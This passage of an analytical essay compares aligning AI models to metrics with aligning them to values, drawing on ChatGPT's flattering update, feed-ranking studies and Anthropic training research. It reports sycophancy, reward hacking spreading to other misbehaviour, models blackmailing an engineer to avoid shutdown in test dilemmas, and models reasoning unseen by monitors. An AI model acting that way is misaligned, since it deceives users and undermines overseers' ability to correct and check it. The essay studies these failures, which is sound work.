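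Longer tests are hard to combine with fast training. Cursor can't test each version for a year if it releases a new one every five hours. It could keep a small group of users on an old version for a year, but this would measure the combined effect of hundreds of updates and wouldn't identify the harmful one. Those users would also have to put up with an outdated model.

A longer engagement test also measures only engagement. If some people came to depend on a flattering chatbot, their activity might still be higher after two years.

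### Human vetoes

OpenAI's testers had no veto, so their unease about the April update didn't stop the launch. OpenAI had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress rather than to block launches. The episode shows that a warning is of little use if nobody has to act on it. It doesn't show how well a veto would work, because a team with a veto might also block many good updates.

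The ad writer provides some evidence for human judgment, since people helped choose the copy that went on to succeed. But they had an easier job than OpenAI's testers, because a repetitive ad is easy to spot, while flattery may only become obvious after many conversations.

To check whether its promise to block launches based on such judgments works, OpenAI could have testers record their verdict on each update before seeing any test results. It could then compare those verdicts with later complaints and surveys, including for updates that testers disliked but the company still released to a small group.

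## Aligning a model to a metric and aligning it to values

The testers who felt uneasy about ChatGPT's April update judged it by something none of OpenAI's launch metrics measured. OpenAI has since added a test for sycophancy, which narrows that gap. Whether better metrics could close every such gap depends on what it means to align a model.

### Two definitions

"Metric alignment" is not a settled term. One precise version is that a model is aligned to a metric M on a set of situations D if its average score there reaches some target t:

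average of M(x, y) over D ≥ t

Here x is a situation and y is what the model does in it. Someone has to choose the metric, the situations and the target, but after that anyone with the data can check the result. A delivery assistant might be aligned to star ratings on last month's chats but not on this month's.

Value alignment means that a model acts according to what people value, including where no metric applies. There is no agreed test for it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical question, how to make a system act reliably on a set of values, and a normative question, what those values should be. A company that tunes its model to a metric answers the normative question when it picks the metric, perhaps without noticing.

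A model can be aligned to a metric without being aligned to values, and vice versa. The flattering version of ChatGPT did well on users' votes, and a more candid version might have done worse.

### Six things a model could be aligned with

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. He doesn't discuss product metrics in these terms, but most of them fit somewhere on his list:

| Target | What the model does | A metric close to it | How it can go wrong |
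|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Score on an instruction-following test | It takes my words too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Dissatisfied follow-up messages | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | Clicks, days active, edits kept | I may choose things that are bad for me |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A verdict from someone who has checked the result | An informed person can still want something harmful |
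| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Surveys of health, loneliness or well-being | What is good for me may wrong somebody else |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | None in common use | People disagree about the principles and about who should choose them |

Star ratings and thumbs-up votes don't fit neatly into either revealed or informed preferences. They are opinions people state, whereas revealed preferences come from what people do, and a vote that takes one second is hardly an informed preference.

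Most of the metrics in the five cases belong in the third row, and Gabriel has the most objections to that row. One is that many preferences can explain the same behaviour. If a customer accepts a refund within seconds, she may prefer money to a replacement, she may be in a hurry, or she may not have seen the other option. The record is the same in all three cases, but the best offer to make her next time differs.

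Behaviour also reveals preferences only about choices people face, so it provides little guidance for rare situations such as emergencies. And people adapt to what they are used to, so a customer who has only had terrible support may be delighted with support that is still bad.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for value alignment. Its example is that a person can click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice.

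### What people engage with and what they say they want

Twitter's feed is a good test of how far revealed and stated preferences diverge. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement, and the 10 newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user all of these tweets in random order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

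The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

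Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement ranking. People also said they slightly preferred the tweets it chose overall, so engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. But it failed on political tweets, and a company that looked only at the overall average would have missed that.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about 20 tweets per person by what that person had said they wanted. The new top 10 were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences can therefore be a better target than clicks and still not fully reflect people's values, if those values include fairness to opponents. Each set of 20 tweets may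 also have included few polite ones from the other side to promote.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later study, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feed of X (formerly Twitter) directly with users' values. They asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

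The type of engagement may explain this. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If everything else had a weight of 1, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total. The data on personal engagement come from just 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs an experimental test. If it's right, X could bring its feed closer to its users' values just by changing the weights in its metric.

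### The case for a good enough metric

The feed results suggest that the trouble is bad metrics, and that value alignment is simply metric alignment with a good enough one. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A function V can represent what people value, by giving every possible action in every situation a score.
2. Somebody can build a metric M that stays close to V.
3. Training on M produces a model that scores well on M wherever people use it.
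4. A model that scores well on V everywhere is value-aligned, and value alignment requires nothing more.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. The argument is also attractive because nobody knows how to train a model without a score or loss of some kind. Even researchers who say they are teaching values to a model use test results to choose between methods.

### Values conflict and change

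The first premise needs a single score, but people's preferences may not fit one. Suppose the delivery company has to choose one default remedy for everybody, and three customers rank the options like this:

| Customer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refund | replacement | credit |
| B | replacement | credit | refund |
| C | credit | refund | replacement |

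Two of the three prefer a refund to a replacement, two prefer a replacement to credit, and two prefer credit to a refund. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because each remedy would need a higher score than itself.

Even one person's preferences may be inconsistent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which people's choices systematically break the rules that a consistent utility function requires.

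The natural reply is that V doesn't have to copy anyone's preferences. It could give more weight to customers who care more, or to those who have lost the most. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth allows the true utility function to be as complicated as necessary, including terms for fairness and justice. Some of his results need only an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, not exact scores. And if values change, the company can update the metric.

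This reply keeps the premise, but it makes V depend on a moral decision about whose wishes count and how much, which collecting more clicks won't settle. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reaches a related conclusion, that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

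Updating the metric also has a problem, because metrics can change what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture and, as Neth reports, objects that a simplified metric distorts what people care about when it replaces a complex value. For example, someone may buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the number of steps. A product team that discusses engagement every Monday could come to see engagement as the purpose of the product. The metric would then closely match the team's values only because those values had moved towards it.

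### Situations that nobody measured

The second premise requires M to stay close to V everywhere, but a metric is based on situations that somebody has measured. The delivery company may have thousands of ratings from people whose food arrived cold and none from a customer with a nut allergy who has just eaten the wrong dish.

Metrics also leave out qualities that are hard to measure. Neth re-examines the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on omitted attributes and finds its conditions both too weak and too strong. They guarantee a loss only if the omitted quality can fall far enough, and they exclude any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance:

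- at the start, some omitted quality is above its minimum
- every possible outcome with that quality at its minimum is worse than the start.

If this holds and all the qualities draw on the same limited resources, maximizing the metric drives that quality to its minimum and so leaves people worse off than before.

Suppose again that a reply has room for a total of 10 units of friendliness (a) and explanation (c), and that the metric counts only a. This time the reply's value is √a + √c, which can't fall below zero.

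| Start (a, c) | Value at the start | Value with the metric at its maximum (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| (4, 4) | 4.00 | 3.16 |

The best possible reply, at (5, 5), is worth 4.47, so maximising the metric fails to reach it from either starting point. But only the second company ends up worse off. This kind of tuning can do more harm to an assistant that is already fairly good and balanced than to a poor one.

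Neth concludes that anyone who wants to maximise a utility function faces a dilemma. A broad one might capture what people care about, but nobody can write it down, and maximising a narrow one that is easy to write down eventually does harm. His results don't indicate how soon the harm would come, and he accepts that proxies can be useful if nobody optimises them too hard.

His most practical suggestion is to optimise a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires somebody who can tell when that happens without relying on the proxy, as OpenAI's testers partly could.

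Another response is to use a metric that applies to every situation. A company could write down its principles and have a language model judge any reply against them, including the reply to the customer with the allergy. This improves on star ratings. But the judge's scores in unfamiliar situations are predictions, and they may be wrong in the cases where the company has no other data.

### Whether training delivers what the metric asks for

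The third premise is an example of what Maier and colleagues call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. They argue that this is practically always false, even when the objective is perfect. A trained model's shortfall has three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

With invented numbers for the average loss in real use:

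| Model | Loss | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The best conceivable | 0.10 | – |
| The best that this network can represent | 0.12 | 0.02 (approximation error) |
| The one that best fits the training data | 0.17 | 0.05 (estimation error) |
| The one that training actually found | 0.20 | 0.03 (optimisation error) |

Maier and colleagues' claim that none of the three errors can be negative isn't quite right, because stopping training early can produce a model that does better in real use than the one that best fits the training data. Their conclusion still stands, because the total can't be negative and will almost never be exactly zero.

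That conclusion is weak, though, because a refund classifier that makes one mistake in a million also fails to satisfy its objective, and nobody would call it misaligned. Maier and colleagues therefore go further, arguing that under strong optimisation such gaps can make results on the goal worsen while the metric rises. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they argue, developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on how hard they optimise. Without one, they expect humans to lose control of such systems.

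They treat this harmful pattern as a plausible default because a general-purpose model can go wrong in many ways that the metric doesn't cover. But having many ways to go wrong doesn't make the errors heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the open reward models they tested. Uncertainty about the turning point is still a good reason to stop early.

### Good scores for the wrong reasons

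Suppose two delivery assistants refuse every unwarranted refund in a test. One applies the company's rules, while the other refuses any claim above €50 because all the unwarranted claims in its training data happened to be that large. Their scores are identical until a customer is owed €60 and the second assistant refuses to refund it. Maier and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which an image model learned to associate insects with leaves and could fail when an insect appeared on a different background.

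A defender of the argument can reply that the €60 customer belongs in the test, because the third premise covers every situation in which people use the model. Any difference in behaviour would then eventually change the score. That is true in principle, but no test includes every situation, and a finite set of examples always fits many different rules.

The company could also try to measure the model's reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's researchers are putting more work into inspecting models' internal activity because they worry that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. One recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore becoming a less reliable check. Training against this check can also ruin it, as Google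 found when it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts.

Some moral theories require more than consistently good behaviour. Gabriel notes that Kantian theories require an agent that understands what a reason is, whereas training by reward fits most naturally with theories in which an action's results determine whether it is right. This difference hardly matters for a delivery assistant, since the customer needs only the right remedy. The assistant's reasons matter mainly because they determine what it will do in situations the company hasn't tested.

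### Does good behaviour carry over?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned reward hacking during training also began to misbehave in other ways. Training on a flawed metric can therefore worsen behaviour that the metric doesn't cover.

For good behaviour, the most detailed evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas of this type:

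| Training examples | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, but it also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The AI behaves well in all these examples, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from how it explains itself or from some other difference in the quality of the replies.

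In the test, the AI faces a dilemma and can act on it, whereas in the advice examples it only talks to a person who faces one. Despite this difference, training on the advice examples achieved the same score with about 1/28 of the data. The resulting model also did best on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like cases had raised the test score without improving audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

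Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations unlike those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on the broader material.

These results don't establish that the model now understands ethics. The "reasons" in the training data are explanations addressed to the user, so the model may partly have learned to write like a thoughtful person. Having Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles was the most important step in producing the advice data. Misbehaviour was 19% without this step, but the rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways at once. Anthropic also wrote the principles, produced the data and ran the audits, so the audits may miss some of the same problems that the training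 missed. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewarded that.

Seven months later, Lindsey was still writing that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Consistent with this, *Teaching Claude Why* found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name, as if some of its good behaviour were tied to the character called Claude.

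Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that raised scores on several public safety benchmarks at once, for ten known problems including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

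So optimising safety metrics can produce improvements that carry over. The agents had to do well on several benchmarks without losing general ability, which probably helped, since a trick that works on one test is less likely to work on all of them. Researchers also already knew how to measure these problems. Anthropic cautions that the audits are themselves only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

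OpenAI has moved in a similar direction to Anthropic. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on the grounds that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. A company can check fairly easily whether a model followed an instruction, but when there was none, someone first has to decide what a good answer would have been.
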